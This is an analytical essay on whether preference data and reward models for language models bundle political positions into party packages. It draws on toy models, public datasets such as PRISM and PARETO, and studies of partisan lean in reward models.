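The Borda result assumes that training can give each answer any score, independently of the others. But in real reward models, as Halpern and colleagues point out, a single set of parameters produces all the scores, so changing one answer's score also changes others. A judgement about A can therefore affect B's score.

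A small model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The answers for and against policy A differ by 1 unit of a feature specific to A, and by *c* units of a feature that both issues share, such as vocabulary typical of one party. The answers for and against B differ by 1 unit of a feature specific to B and by the same *c* units of the shared feature. All the weights start at zero, and the developers train only on A. Standard training (gradient descent) increases each weight in proportion to how much the two A answers differ on that feature. The score gap on B then becomes

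$$\text{gap}_B = \text{gap}_A \times \frac{c^2}{1+c^2}$$

No annotator has expressed a view on B, but if *c* is 1, a gap of 0.41 on A produces a gap of 0.20 on B, and the model predicts that 55% of people would choose the answer in favour of B. If *c* is 0.5, the gap on B is 0.08 and the prediction is 52%.

The two crowds would again produce identical results, since both contain 60 supporters of A. The base model links the issues because it learned from its training text that certain positions and phrases go together. Preference training only has to reinforce one of these to shift the model toward the others, which is bundling in Converse's dynamic sense.

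Judgements about B would correct the error. B has its own feature in this model, so training on both issues can fit any pair of majorities exactly. The spillover should therefore be largest on issues that the preference data barely cover. But if the shared feature were the only one, more data would not correct the error. If 60% of annotators favoured A and 40% favoured B, the model would predict 50% for both. Halpern and colleagues describe a more extreme theorem, in which a reward model with limited features ranks two answers in the opposite order from every annotator.

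Some indirect evidence suggests that language models conflate positions with the vocabulary that usually accompanies them. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, studied text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent passages so that similar passages get similar numbers. They had a language model rewrite each opinion in two ways, once reversing the opinion but keeping most of the words, and once keeping the opinion but changing the words. Three widely used embedding models rated the reversed opinion as closer to the original in roughly 73% to 94% of cases. On unaltered opinions, the same models identified which of two statements a person preferred 58% to 60% of the time, partly because people who agree tend to use the same words.

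A reward model built on such features might learn to reward a party's vocabulary when the annotators were judging only its gun policy. It would then favour the same vocabulary in answers about abortion. This is an inference, because Blair and colleagues tested embeddings rather than reward models and compared opinions within a topic. Graham and colleagues' economics experiment showed that cross-issue transfer occurs in some models, and Törnberg and colleagues found it in Qwen after preference training.

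### When answers contain several positions

Many prompts invite an answer that covers more than one issue. If someone asks what the next government should do, for example, an answer might support policies A and B, only one of them, or neither. A reward model trained on pooled preferences can learn from such answers which combinations of positions annotators prefer, even without data on who the annotators are. Whether it does depends on how annotators judge answers that support one policy but not the other.

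Annotators might count the positions they agree with and choose at random when there is a tie. When the correlated crowd compares the "both" answer with the "neither" answer, 45 people choose "both", 25 choose "neither" and the 30 cross-pressured people split evenly, giving 60 to 40. In the uncorrelated crowd, 36 people choose "both" and so do half of the 48 cross-pressured people, which again makes 60. All the other comparisons also come out the same in the two crowds, so the model still doesn't learn the correlation.

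Annotators might instead choose the answer that matches their views completely, and pick at random if neither does. The table gives each answer's average win rate against the other three.

| Answer supports | Counting positions, either crowd | Complete match, correlated crowd | Complete match, uncorrelated crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both policies | 60% | 63% | 57% |
| Only A | 50% | 43% | 49% |
| Only B | 50% | 43% | 49% |
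| Neither policy | 40% | 50% | 44% |

When annotators want an answer to match their views on both issues, the model learns from the correlated crowd to rank answers that support only one policy last. They rank even below the answer that supports neither, although that answer opposes the majority on both issues. Adding support for A to an answer that supports B raises its win rate from 43% to 63%, but adding it to an answer that supports neither policy lowers the win rate from 50% to 43%. The model has learned to treat the two positions as a bundle, because the value it gives a position on A depends on the position on B.

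Real annotators probably fall between these two extremes. Bonomi's experiment on abortion and trade suggests that one disliked position can make readers dislike an answer they would otherwise like. But Bonomi measured persuasion by a person with known opinions, and annotators may be more forgiving of a chatbot.

Forced choices also hide the strength of cross-pressured people's opinions. An annotator who supports A but not B, and must choose between "both" and "neither", has a good reason to reject each answer. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows that models like Bradley-Terry reduce all of a person's reasons to a single difference in score, so a conflict between two firm opinions looks the same as having no opinion.

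Packages can also come from whoever wrote the answers. Suppose annotators care only about A, but the available answers support either both policies or neither. If the "both" answer wins 60% of the time, the comparisons don't show which position caused the wins. A reward model that treats the two positions alike will assign each half of the 0.41 reward gap, so B will gain support that no annotator intended. Language models write many of the answers that annotators compare, so a base model that already tends to combine certain positions could create this problem by itself.

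### When a reward model guesses what type of person you are

Personalised reward models use information about which choices came from the same person. This should help them serve people who disagree with the majority. It also lets them learn directly how annotators' opinions correlate.

A popular design is the low-rank reward model. It assumes that a small number of shared scoring rules, mixed in different proportions, can describe everyone's preferences. The reward that person *u* gives to answer *y* for prompt *x* is

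$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,R_k(x,y)$$

The *K* functions R₁ to R_K are the same for everyone, but each person has their own weights w. "Low-rank" means that *K* is much smaller than the number of people. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) learn the functions and weights together from choices labeled by person. To add a new person, they keep the functions fixed and estimate only that person's weights, which takes very little data. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on the same formula to separate the preferences people share from those that differ between them.

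LoRe was tested on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and people from 75 countries. Given about four choices from each new person, it correctly predicted 71% of their other choices, compared with 61% for a pooled model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new person's weights. Ten choices can't cover someone's views on every subject, so the model has to infer the rest from data on similar people.

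In the simplest version, the model describes each person by one number. LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so it would need two functions, one rewarding support for both policies and one rewarding opposition to both. Freedman allows negative weights, so one function would do. Either way, the model learns where a person stands on A and predicts the same position on B. In the correlated crowd, this prediction is right for the 70 people who support both policies (45) or neither (25), and wrong for the 30 who are cross-pressured.

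A pooled model does worse overall but spreads its errors differently. It predicts that everyone supports B, which is right for 60 people.

| Correct predictions about B | Pooled model | One-dimensional personalised model |
|---|---|---|
| 70 people who support both or neither | 45 (64%) | 70 (100%) |
| 30 cross-pressured people | 15 (50%) | 0 (0%) |
| All 100 people | 60 (60%) | 70 (70%) |

Personalisation raises average accuracy by ten percentage points, but the personalised model gets every prediction wrong for cross-pressured people, who side with one party on some issues and the other party on others. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the personalised model was better for everybody.

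A careful model would predict a probability. Of the 60 people who support A, 45 also support B, so it should give a supporter of A a 75% chance of supporting B. It should give an opponent of A a 37.5% chance. But the one-dimensional model can't properly correct this prediction when it gets more data about a person. If someone chooses the answer in favour of A and the answer against B, the best-fitting position is in the middle, where the model predicts a 50% chance of support for each policy. More choices of the same kind won't stop the model from treating this person as having no firm opinion on either policy.

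More dimensions help, but a model needs quite a lot of them. Ten yes-or-no issues allow 1,024 combinations of positions. With two shared functions, LoRe's weights can only move along a line from one function to the other, and the favoured answer on each issue can switch at most once along the way. Ten switches divide the line into at most 11 segments, so the model can represent at most 11 combinations. Three functions allow at most 56. Developers keep the number of functions, *K*, small so that they can estimate a new user's preferences from a few choices, but this also makes the model represent unusual combinations of opinions as closer to common ones.

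A small model won't necessarily use one of its few dimensions for party, because training favours the differences between people that best explain their choices. In the correlated crowd, a single party-like dimension captures (1 + 0.375) / 2, or 69%, of the variation in opinions on A and B. With ten issues and an average correlation of 0.12, which Baldassarri and Gelman found between issues from different domains, it would capture only about 21%. That is still about twice as much as any one issue alone, so a model trained on a dataset about politics would probably learn party first. In a general dataset, people may differ more in the length or tone they prefer, and the model might then learn very little about party.

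A model can also personalise without separate weights, by using information about the user from the conversation. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on choices labelled with the user's party, then asked them new questions as a Democrat and as a Republican. The party label changed 19% to 24% of Mistral-7B's answers, but only 3% to 4% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's. They ran this test once per model. A model that relies on the party label has to give the same package of opinions to every user who supplies only that label.

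No published study seems to have tested personalised reward models on cross-pressured people. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) comes closest, with a test on users whose preferences diverge from the majority's. A pooled reward model failed to capture their preferences, a separate model for each person preserved them, and a personalised model that shared information between people did so only partly. This is what one would expect if sharing information pulls unusual people towards common types. But these users were unusual because they disagreed with the majority, whereas a cross-pressured person can agree with the majority on every issue and still hold a rare combination of views.

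Recommendation systems face a similar problem. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (2025) compared two ways of recommending news to different political groups. The "devout and diverse" group, whose members hold an unusual mix of views, clicked on fewer recommendations than any other group except the politically disengaged. The method that relied on users' nearest neighbours fitted the devout and diverse especially badly. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) found a comparable weakness in language models told to write as a person with an untypical opinion, though it tested prompts rather than reward models.

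### When an AI writes the judgements

If one language model replaces the human annotators and judges every answer by its own standards, the data contain that model's lean on each issue. They don't contain the differences between people from which a reward model could learn that certain opinions go together. The judge could still teach bundling by marking down answers that mix the parties' positions, for example as inconsistent.

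The risk is greater when the AI imitates many different people. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a language model reads a person's profile and predicts which answer that person would prefer. Developers then train on these predictions as if they were the person's own choices. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others, so the training data can represent some people's preferences poorly.

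Suppose the AI has to fill in each person's view on B from their view on A, using the fact that 75% of A's supporters and 37.5% of A's opponents support B. If it always records the likelier answer, all 60 supporters of A become supporters of B, and all 40 opponents of A become opponents of B. The correlation rises from 0.375 to 1, and the 30 cross-pressured people are no longer recorded as such. B still has exactly 60 supporters, so a pooled reward model would learn the same gap of 0.41 as before, and checking the totals would not reveal the error. A personalised reward model would learn that everyone follows the party line.

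Recording probabilities avoids this exaggeration if the probabilities are right. Ding and colleagues keep probabilities for comparisons that no human has labelled. But the AI's predictions about people may be too partisan, as Bang and colleagues found when they asked models to answer surveys as real respondents.

Even perfectly accurate probabilities describe cross-pressured people, who support only one of the two policies, badly. Ding and colleagues measure the quality of a person's labels by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the person's actual choice, where 0 is perfect and 1 is as wrong as possible. If the AI predicts a 75% chance that someone supports B, the error is 0.25², or 0.06, for a person who supports both policies and 0.75², or 0.56, for a person who supports only A. Across the whole correlated crowd, the average error is 0.09 for people who support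 both or neither and 0.48 for cross-pressured people, about five times as much.

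## Do preference datasets contain party packages?

It is mostly unknown whether real preference data contain party packages, because few public datasets record enough about their annotators to check.

To measure constraint, a researcher needs to know which judgements came from the same person, and that person must have judged answers on at least two logically unrelated issues, such as guns and abortion. To tell whether the linked opinions follow party lines, the researcher also needs to know each annotator's politics. In both cases, the answers in each comparison must take different sides. If both answers about guns favour stricter laws, an annotator's choice may show which one the annotator found clearer, but not where the annotator stands on guns.

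### What the main public datasets record

In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a widely used dataset of about 170,000 comparisons that annotators had judged for helpfulness or harmlessness. The public files show which conversation an annotator chose, but not who the annotator was. Datasets often omit this information. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) notes that the major public preference datasets either use a single annotator or merge several people's judgements into one label. It also cites an analysis by Chalkidis, which found that developers of major models almost stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds after 2022. Outsiders therefore know even less about the private data used to train commercial chatbots.

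More than 13,500 volunteers built OpenAssistant, another public dataset, but it doesn't record their politics. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the annotators of both Anthropic's dataset and OpenAssistant as unrepresentative.

PRISM, the dataset on which Bose and colleagues tested LoRe, links every rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it, and many of its conversations are about controversial subjects. But participants wrote their own prompts, so different people didn't judge the same answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* notes that PRISM also doesn't include participants' positions on political issues. A researcher would have to infer these from about five conversations per person.

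Zhang and colleagues' own dataset, Community Alignment, has annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Many of them judged several conversations, and at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers. The dataset lacks the political prompts that would make it well suited to this question.

The closest match is PARETO, the dataset that accompanies *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Its 7,434 American participants were 45% conservative, 15% moderate and 40% liberal. Each participant stated their own position on four of 20 issues, then read and rated one AI answer about each issue.

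| Dataset | Size | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful–harmless data | About 170,000 comparisons | Annotators' identities and politics |
| OpenAssistant | 461,292 quality ratings | Annotators' politics |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people | Shared prompts and positions on issues |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | Political prompts |
| PARETO | 29,736 ratings of whether people approved of an answer | Choices between two answers |

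The people who rated answers for PARETO held loose partisan bundles of opinions. In a principal component analysis, the single scale that captured the most variation in participants' positions was a liberal–conservative one. But positions on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to this scale, and participants didn't consistently take the same political side on all four of their issues. The analysis used participants' stated positions, not their ratings of AI answers, so it doesn't show how much of this bundling appears in the ratings.

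### How much of a bundle survives in people's choices?

People's choices between answers are less tightly linked than their opinions, because they also choose for reasons unrelated to politics, such as clarity or length. Suppose each of two issues divides annotators in half, and each annotator chooses the answer they agree with a proportion *q* of the time, independently on each issue. Then

$$\text{correlation between choices} = (2q-1)^2 \times \text{correlation between opinions}$$

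If opinions correlate at 0.40 and annotators' choices match their opinions 75% of the time, the choices correlate at only 0.10. If they match 55% of the time, the correlation is 0.004, which is too small to detect in any realistic dataset.

The PARETO ratings suggest that a lot depends on how one-sided the answers are. The researchers had GPT-5.4 argue for each side of every issue, and also write balanced answers with a short paragraph for each side. They compared these with the default answers of five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was:

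| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude's default | 0.64 | 0.70 |

A person's ratings of one-sided answers indicate a good deal about their politics, ratings of default answers less, and ratings of balanced answers almost nothing. Averaging across issues can hide differences that go in opposite directions. For example, liberals and conservatives gave Grok's default answers almost the same average approval, but liberals liked its answers on abortion more and conservatives liked its answers on deportation more.

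People seem to dislike an answer from the other side more than they like one from their own. Liberals gave liberal answers 0.75 and balanced answers 0.69, while conservatives gave liberal answers 0.47 and balanced answers 0.68. Conservative answers showed the same pattern with the groups reversed. Disagreement also mattered more than agreement in Bonomi's experiment on abortion and trade. An annotator's choices may therefore be a better guide to the positions they reject than to the ones they support.

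Preference data can also miss a bundle because the answers people compare are too similar. Zhang and colleagues showed 15,000 people in five countries everyday questions and asked them to choose between answers that reflected different values. Someone grieving, for instance, might want religious or secular comfort. Choices varied widely within every country, but the answers that 21 language models gave in English matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking the model for diverse answers raised this to 60%.

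Bundling is especially hard to detect when answers lack variety, because it shows only when an annotator has a real choice on two issues. If answers took different sides on only 15% of political prompts, an annotator who judged one prompt on each of two issues would have a real choice on both about 2% of the time (0.15²). At 60%, the annotator would have one 36% of the time. Zhang and colleagues measured broad values rather than policy positions, so the true figures for political prompts may be quite different.

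### What can a count of political texts show?

Researchers can count the political positions in the texts even without information about annotators. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues did this for several open models, including OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). Two language models classified a large sample of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then labelled documents as supporting, opposing or taking no clear position on each of eight policies.

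The researchers checked the method on 200 documents that two people had labelled by hand. The two people agreed moderately well (average kappa 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Against the final human labels, GPT-5.4-mini had an F1 score of 0.81, which is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. In a separate test on news articles, the left–right sorting identified 75% of right-leaning articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones, so the study may underestimate how much of the text leans left.

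About 2% of the documents in OLMo 2's preference data had a political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1, compared with 2.8 to 1 in the data from the main stage of pretraining. The next table shows how many documents supported and opposed each policy, and the share that took the left-wing side.

| Policy | Pretraining: for / against | Preference data: for / against | Left-wing share: pretraining | Left-wing share: preference data |
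|---|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 1,513 / 376 | 1,312 / 73 | 80% | 95% |
| Civil rights and gender equality | 4,219 / 1,137 | 2,796 / 221 | 79% | 93% |
| A larger welfare state | 1,427 / 438 | 583 / 71 | 77% | 89% |
| Public spending cuts | 363 / 1,289 | 50 / 398 | 78% | 89% |
| International cooperation | 859 / 534 | 373 / 96 | 62% | 80% |
| Free markets | 681 / 2,134 | 195 / 668 | 76% | 77% |
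| Limits on immigration | 413 / 588 | 76 / 160 | 59% | 68% |
| Law and order | 1,310 / 1,774 | 311 / 485 | 58% | 61% |

The left-wing share is higher in the preference data on all eight issues, though only barely on free markets. This is evidence of a left-wing lean, but the totals for each issue can't show whether the positions occur together. In the preference data, 1,312 documents support environmental protection and 583 support a larger welfare state. These totals would be the same whether all of the 583 were among the 1,312 or none were. Since Ceron and colleagues looked for positions on all eight policies, their labels could show how often two positions appear in the same document. That would reveal bundles in the texts, but not in the opinions of the people who judged them.

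The published counts also combine the answers annotators chose with the ones they rejected. If both answers in a pair support environmental protection, the pair adds to the left-wing total without rewarding the left-wing position. If annotators usually rejected the left-wing answer, the counts would lean left while training pushed the model to the right.

Ceron and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93, across eight issues, between the positions in OLMo 3's preference data and those of the model after training on them, so the model leans furthest left on the issues where the data do. This correlation doesn't measure bundling either, because it compares issues rather than many people. The base model's positions had a correlation of 0.92 with those in its main pretraining data, so the pattern was there before preference training began.

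The small amount of political text may affect bundling more than the text's political lean does, because spillover between issues should be largest where the data contain few judgements. About 2% of documents are political, and they are spread over many subjects, so most political issues could have few judgements.

### Where Democrats and Republicans agree

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked members of both parties to compare AI answers head to head and judge their political slant. The participants did not know which model had written each answer. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics.

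Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans saw a stronger slant. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's models, which were on average indistinguishable from neutral.

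In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round with models released by late summer 2025. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers higher in quality than answers that favoured either party.

This seems to conflict with PARETO, where people preferred answers from their own side to balanced ones by about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale. One possible reason is that people tend to see answers they agree with as neutral, so participants in the other study may have called some of those answers unslanted. PARETO avoids this problem because the researchers decided in advance which answers were balanced. One study also asked about quality and the other about approval. In both, however, people were fairly content with answers that didn't take their side, which should weaken the partisan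 signal in preference data when balanced answers are available. Abortion is an exception, since conservatives' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers than for ones that argued their side.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that members of both parties notice the same slant, but their results don't show whether a person who prefers left-leaning answers about guns also prefers them about abortion. Noticing a slant also doesn't mean disliking it, since a Democrat can recognise an answer as left-leaning and still think it is the better one.

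### The missing correlation

The direct test would be to correlate people's judgements of answers on one issue with the same people's judgements on an unrelated issue. Neither the main results of PARETO nor the published summaries of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study include this analysis, though it may exist for other data. Törnberg and colleagues' study can't provide it because its users were simulated.

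Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's downloadable data contain about 18 evaluations per person. If each person's evaluations covered several topics, the data might allow a version of the test, although it would mostly measure perceived slant rather than preference.

PARETO allows a rough version too. Each participant rated answers on four issues, which gives six pairs of ratings per person and about 44,600 in total. A quarter of the answers argued for one side, so about one pair in 16, or 2,800 pairs, consists of two one-sided answers. Ratings could also be correlated because some people rate everything highly. To separate this from party packages, a researcher could compare pairs of answers from the same political side with pairs from opposite sides. Rating everything highly raises the correlation in both cases, while party packages raise it for same-side pairs and lower it for opposite-side pairs.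 With 2,800 pairs, this comparison could detect an average effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.05. But the 20 issues form 190 combinations, each with only about 15 of these pairs, so it couldn't show whether judgements about two specific issues, such as guns and abortion, go together.

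## Do reward models favour one party's positions?

Few preference datasets record which person made each judgement, so researchers have more often studied public reward models. These can score any text, including political statements, so researchers can easily see which of two opposing statements a model scores higher.

### Scores for matched statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, reported what they believed was the first evidence of a political lean in reward models. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic, in a similar style and length. They scored the statements with three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The largest model, UltraRM,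 had the strongest left lean, but the three differed in their training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

Left-leaning annotators may not fully explain why reward models favour left-leaning statements, because Fulay and colleagues also found this preference in models trained on data with almost no politics. They took three sizes of a base model called Pythia and trained each on four datasets of true and false answers, such as science questions and facts from Wikipedia. They first removed the few political items, which made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward model scored left-leaning statements higher.

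Style might explain this if, for instance, both false statements and right-leaning ones contain more words like "not". To check, the researchers trained a much simpler model that used only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on one of the four datasets, a set of basic facts written by language models, but not on the other three. The researchers did not determine the cause. In MIT News' *Study*, Yoon Kim, an MIT professor who wasn't involved, suggested that language models learn "entangled representations", so training for one task can bring out unintended biases elsewhere. His explanation resembles the idea that a judgement about one policy could change the score of another through shared internal features.

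Fulay and colleagues' regression estimates a baseline gap between the scores of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, plus an adjustment for each topic. An adjustment near zero means that the topic has the baseline gap, which favours the left, not that it has no gap. The table shows the sum of the two figures for nine of the 15 topics. Positive numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher.

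| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Renewable energy | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Gun control | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Labour unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Health care | 0.54 | −0.02 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Immigration | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

The two columns come from different models with different score scales, so it is safer to compare the signs than the sizes. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the preference-trained models lean clearly left on 14 of the 15 topics and have no clear lean on taxation. The fact-trained models lean clearly left on seven topics and clearly right on two, the death penalty and taxation. On the other six, including health care and the minimum wage, the gap is too small to distinguish from zero. (This assumes that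 the baseline is the gap on a topic left out of the list, and that errors on different topics are independent.)

### Is this a party package?

A model that had learned only one political rule, such as "score Democratic positions higher", would lean the same way on every topic. The fact-trained models don't, because they favour the left on unions and the right on the death penalty. The preference-trained models come much closer, but their lean is about four times as large on climate change as on immigration. A single rule could explain that gap only if the climate statements differed far more in how partisan they sound than the immigration statements did.

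This is evidence against a completely uniform package, but not against a partial one. For example, a reward model that adds 0.5 to anything that sounds left-wing, then adds or subtracts a separate amount for each topic, could produce exactly the scores in the first column. A model with 15 unrelated leans and no general preference for the left could produce the same scores. To tell these models apart, a researcher would have to check whether the score for a position on one issue depends on which position on another issue appears with it.

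An easier check would be to test whether the fact-trained models that lean further left on unions also lean further left on guns. Fulay and colleagues trained each of their 12 combinations on five different splits of the data, which gives 60 reward models to compare. Some models give more spread-out scores, which would exaggerate all their gaps, so a researcher would first need to put the scores on a common scale.

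Some of the lean may come from the statements themselves. In one published pair, the left-leaning statement is that clean energy will create jobs, while the right-leaning one is that subsidies waste taxpayers' money. In another, the left-leaning statement supports equal rights for LGBTQ+ people, while the right-leaning one opposes same-sex marriage and adds that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. A reward model trained to prefer friendly, inoffensive answers might favour the left-leaning statement in both pairs because of its tone. A lean on climate change could also partly reflect accuracy, since some of the disagreement is about scientific facts.

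### Comparing reward models with survey groups

Elle used real survey questions and got results that look quite different. Seven public reward models scored every possible answer to 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. A formula then turned each model's scores into percentages, as if the model were a population in which more people chose the higher-scoring answers. Elle compared these percentages with the real answers of 60 groups of Americans, defined by traits such as age, income, region and party.

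The models were closest to people from the South and people with less formal education. They were also relatively close to people with incomes below $30,000 and people who named a party other than the main two, and relatively far from people with more extreme political views.

The seven models largely agreed on which groups they were closest to. For the four party groups (Republicans, Democrats, independents and others), the average rank correlation between two models was 0.83, where 1 means an identical order. Swapping two neighbours in a list of four lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so a typical pair of models differed by about one swap. The correlation measures how much the models agreed with each other, not which party they were closest to.

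The measure of closeness may itself favour some groups. Elle calculated how many steps along the answer scale people would have to move, on average, to turn one set of percentages into the other. This is divided by the largest possible number of steps and subtracted from 1:

$$\text{closeness} = 1 - \frac{\text{average steps}}{\text{number of answers} - 1}$$

Suppose a question has four answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", and a reward model gives each 25%. A divided group splits 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. Changing the model's percentages to match the group's means moving them an average of 0.2 steps along the scale, for a closeness of 0.93. For a group of committed supporters, who split 70%, 20%, 7% and 3%, the average is 1.07 steps and the closeness is 0.64. Committed opponents with the reverse split also get 0.64.

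A model without opinions would therefore seem to agree most with groups whose members disagree among themselves, and least with both political extremes. Elle's results at the extremes fit this pattern. If the seven models' percentages were fairly even, this could also partly explain why they ranked the groups so similarly. Comparing only each model's highest-scored answer with each group's most common answer would help show how much of the result comes from the measure.

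### Can both findings be right?

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Fulay and colleagues gave the models a choice between two opposing statements, so even a small preference for the left counted as a left lean. Elle compared whole distributions of answers, including the moderate ones. By that measure, a slightly left-leaning model can still be closest to a group with mixed opinions.

The questions also differed. The matched statements cover policies on which the American parties disagree, whereas the Pew surveys also include questions about personal relationships and whether robots will take people's jobs. People's region and education don't determine their party. Many less-educated Southerners are Democrats, and others combine conservative social views with left-wing economic ones. A model could be close to this group's views on average without favouring Republican policies.

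Differences between the models are a less likely explanation, because both studies included UltraRM, which leaned further left on the matched statements than the other two models. Elle also found that most of the seven models ranked the survey groups in a similar order.

Neither study is a good guide to the reward models used to train current chatbots. Companies rarely publish these models, and the public ones in both studies are mostly from 2023.

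### How much comes from the base model?

Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model on preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how far the original model's values survive this training. They asked ten leading reward models 54 questions, half of them versions of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half about the worst thing, and looked at which one-word answers scored highest.

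The scores depended on the base model. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Even so, relationship words outnumbered achievement words among the ten highest-scoring words for both.

These public reward models also differed in other ways, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a Llama model and a Gemma model, using identical settings and the same roughly 77,000 preferences. The gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. In a separate series with another dataset, about 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap. But a reward model built on Qwen stayed far from the Llama one even with that much data. Two public reward models trained on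 more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, possibly because their training method preserves more of the original model.

The starting models had already been through their companies' own preference training. Christian and colleagues found the same gap in the versions of Llama and Gemma from before that training, so the earlier annotators probably did not cause it.

A base model's values can affect a chatbot twice, once through the model that developers tune and again through the reward model that guides the tuning. Suppose a base model supports a policy 60% of the time, and the annotators are evenly split on it. An unbiased reward model would leave the 60% unchanged. If the reward model instead inherits a score gap of 0.41 from the same base model, the odds of supporting the policy rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × exp(0.41), or about 2.26. The tuned model then supports the policy 69% of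 the time, although the annotators have no majority either way. (This uses the standard formula for the last stage of training, with β at 1.)

### Are annotators to blame for the lean?

A left-leaning reward model is therefore weak evidence that its annotators lean left. When two reward models learn from the same annotators' choices and end up with different values, the annotators can't be the source of the difference. The models trained on facts also leaned left, although nobody had given them political judgements to learn from.

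The annotators may still be responsible for part of the lean. Preference data made the Llama and Gemma models more alike, so the annotators' choices had some influence. Comparing two base models shows only how they differ, so it cannot reveal a left lean that both learned from similar internet text or acquired from the same annotators. A better test would train each of two base models twice, once on choices by Democrats and once on choices by Republicans. Comparing the results across base models would show what the models inherited, and comparing them across the two sets of choices would show what the annotators added.

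It is also unclear whether reward models inherit party packages. Christian and colleagues measured the models' preferences for single words, not policy positions. One of their results suggests that inherited values need not follow party lines. They used a word list from moral foundations theory, which holds that liberals put the most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and sanctity. On questions that asked what the best thing is, Llama reward models scored words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma reward models did, while Gemma models scored words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Each family combined values that the theory associates with opposite sides.

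### Newer reward models

More recent tests mostly cover values related to politics rather than the parties' positions. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two reward models and four general language models acting as judges on pairs of answers that took opposite sides on World Values Survey statements. Without information about the user, the models strongly favoured secular values over traditional ones. In the United States, secular views are more common among Democrats, but people around the world combine them with various other opinions. Of roughly 94,000 survey respondents, 29% combined secular values with an emphasis on self-expression, and 17% with an emphasis on economic and physical security.

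*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models also give higher scores to text in the style of their own base model, and that this preference is too entangled with content for a simple correction to remove. If a base model learned one party's arguments mostly from text in a style it favours, its reward model might score that party's positions higher because of how they are written. Developers can make such influences easier to spot by calculating the reward from a written list of criteria, as in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which includes two criteria about political arguments. The weight on each criterion then shows how much it adds to the score.

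A reward model with a small average lean can still lean strongly on particular issues. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) found this with stereotypes. Leading reward models preferred sentences that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but preferred sentences that matched stereotypes about gender and professions, so the two tendencies partly cancelled out. Models with higher scores on a standard quality benchmark tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (a correlation of 0.56 across 24 models) but gender stereotypes, if anything, less (−0.37). In these models, opposition to racial stereotypes did not come bundled with opposition to gender stereotypes.

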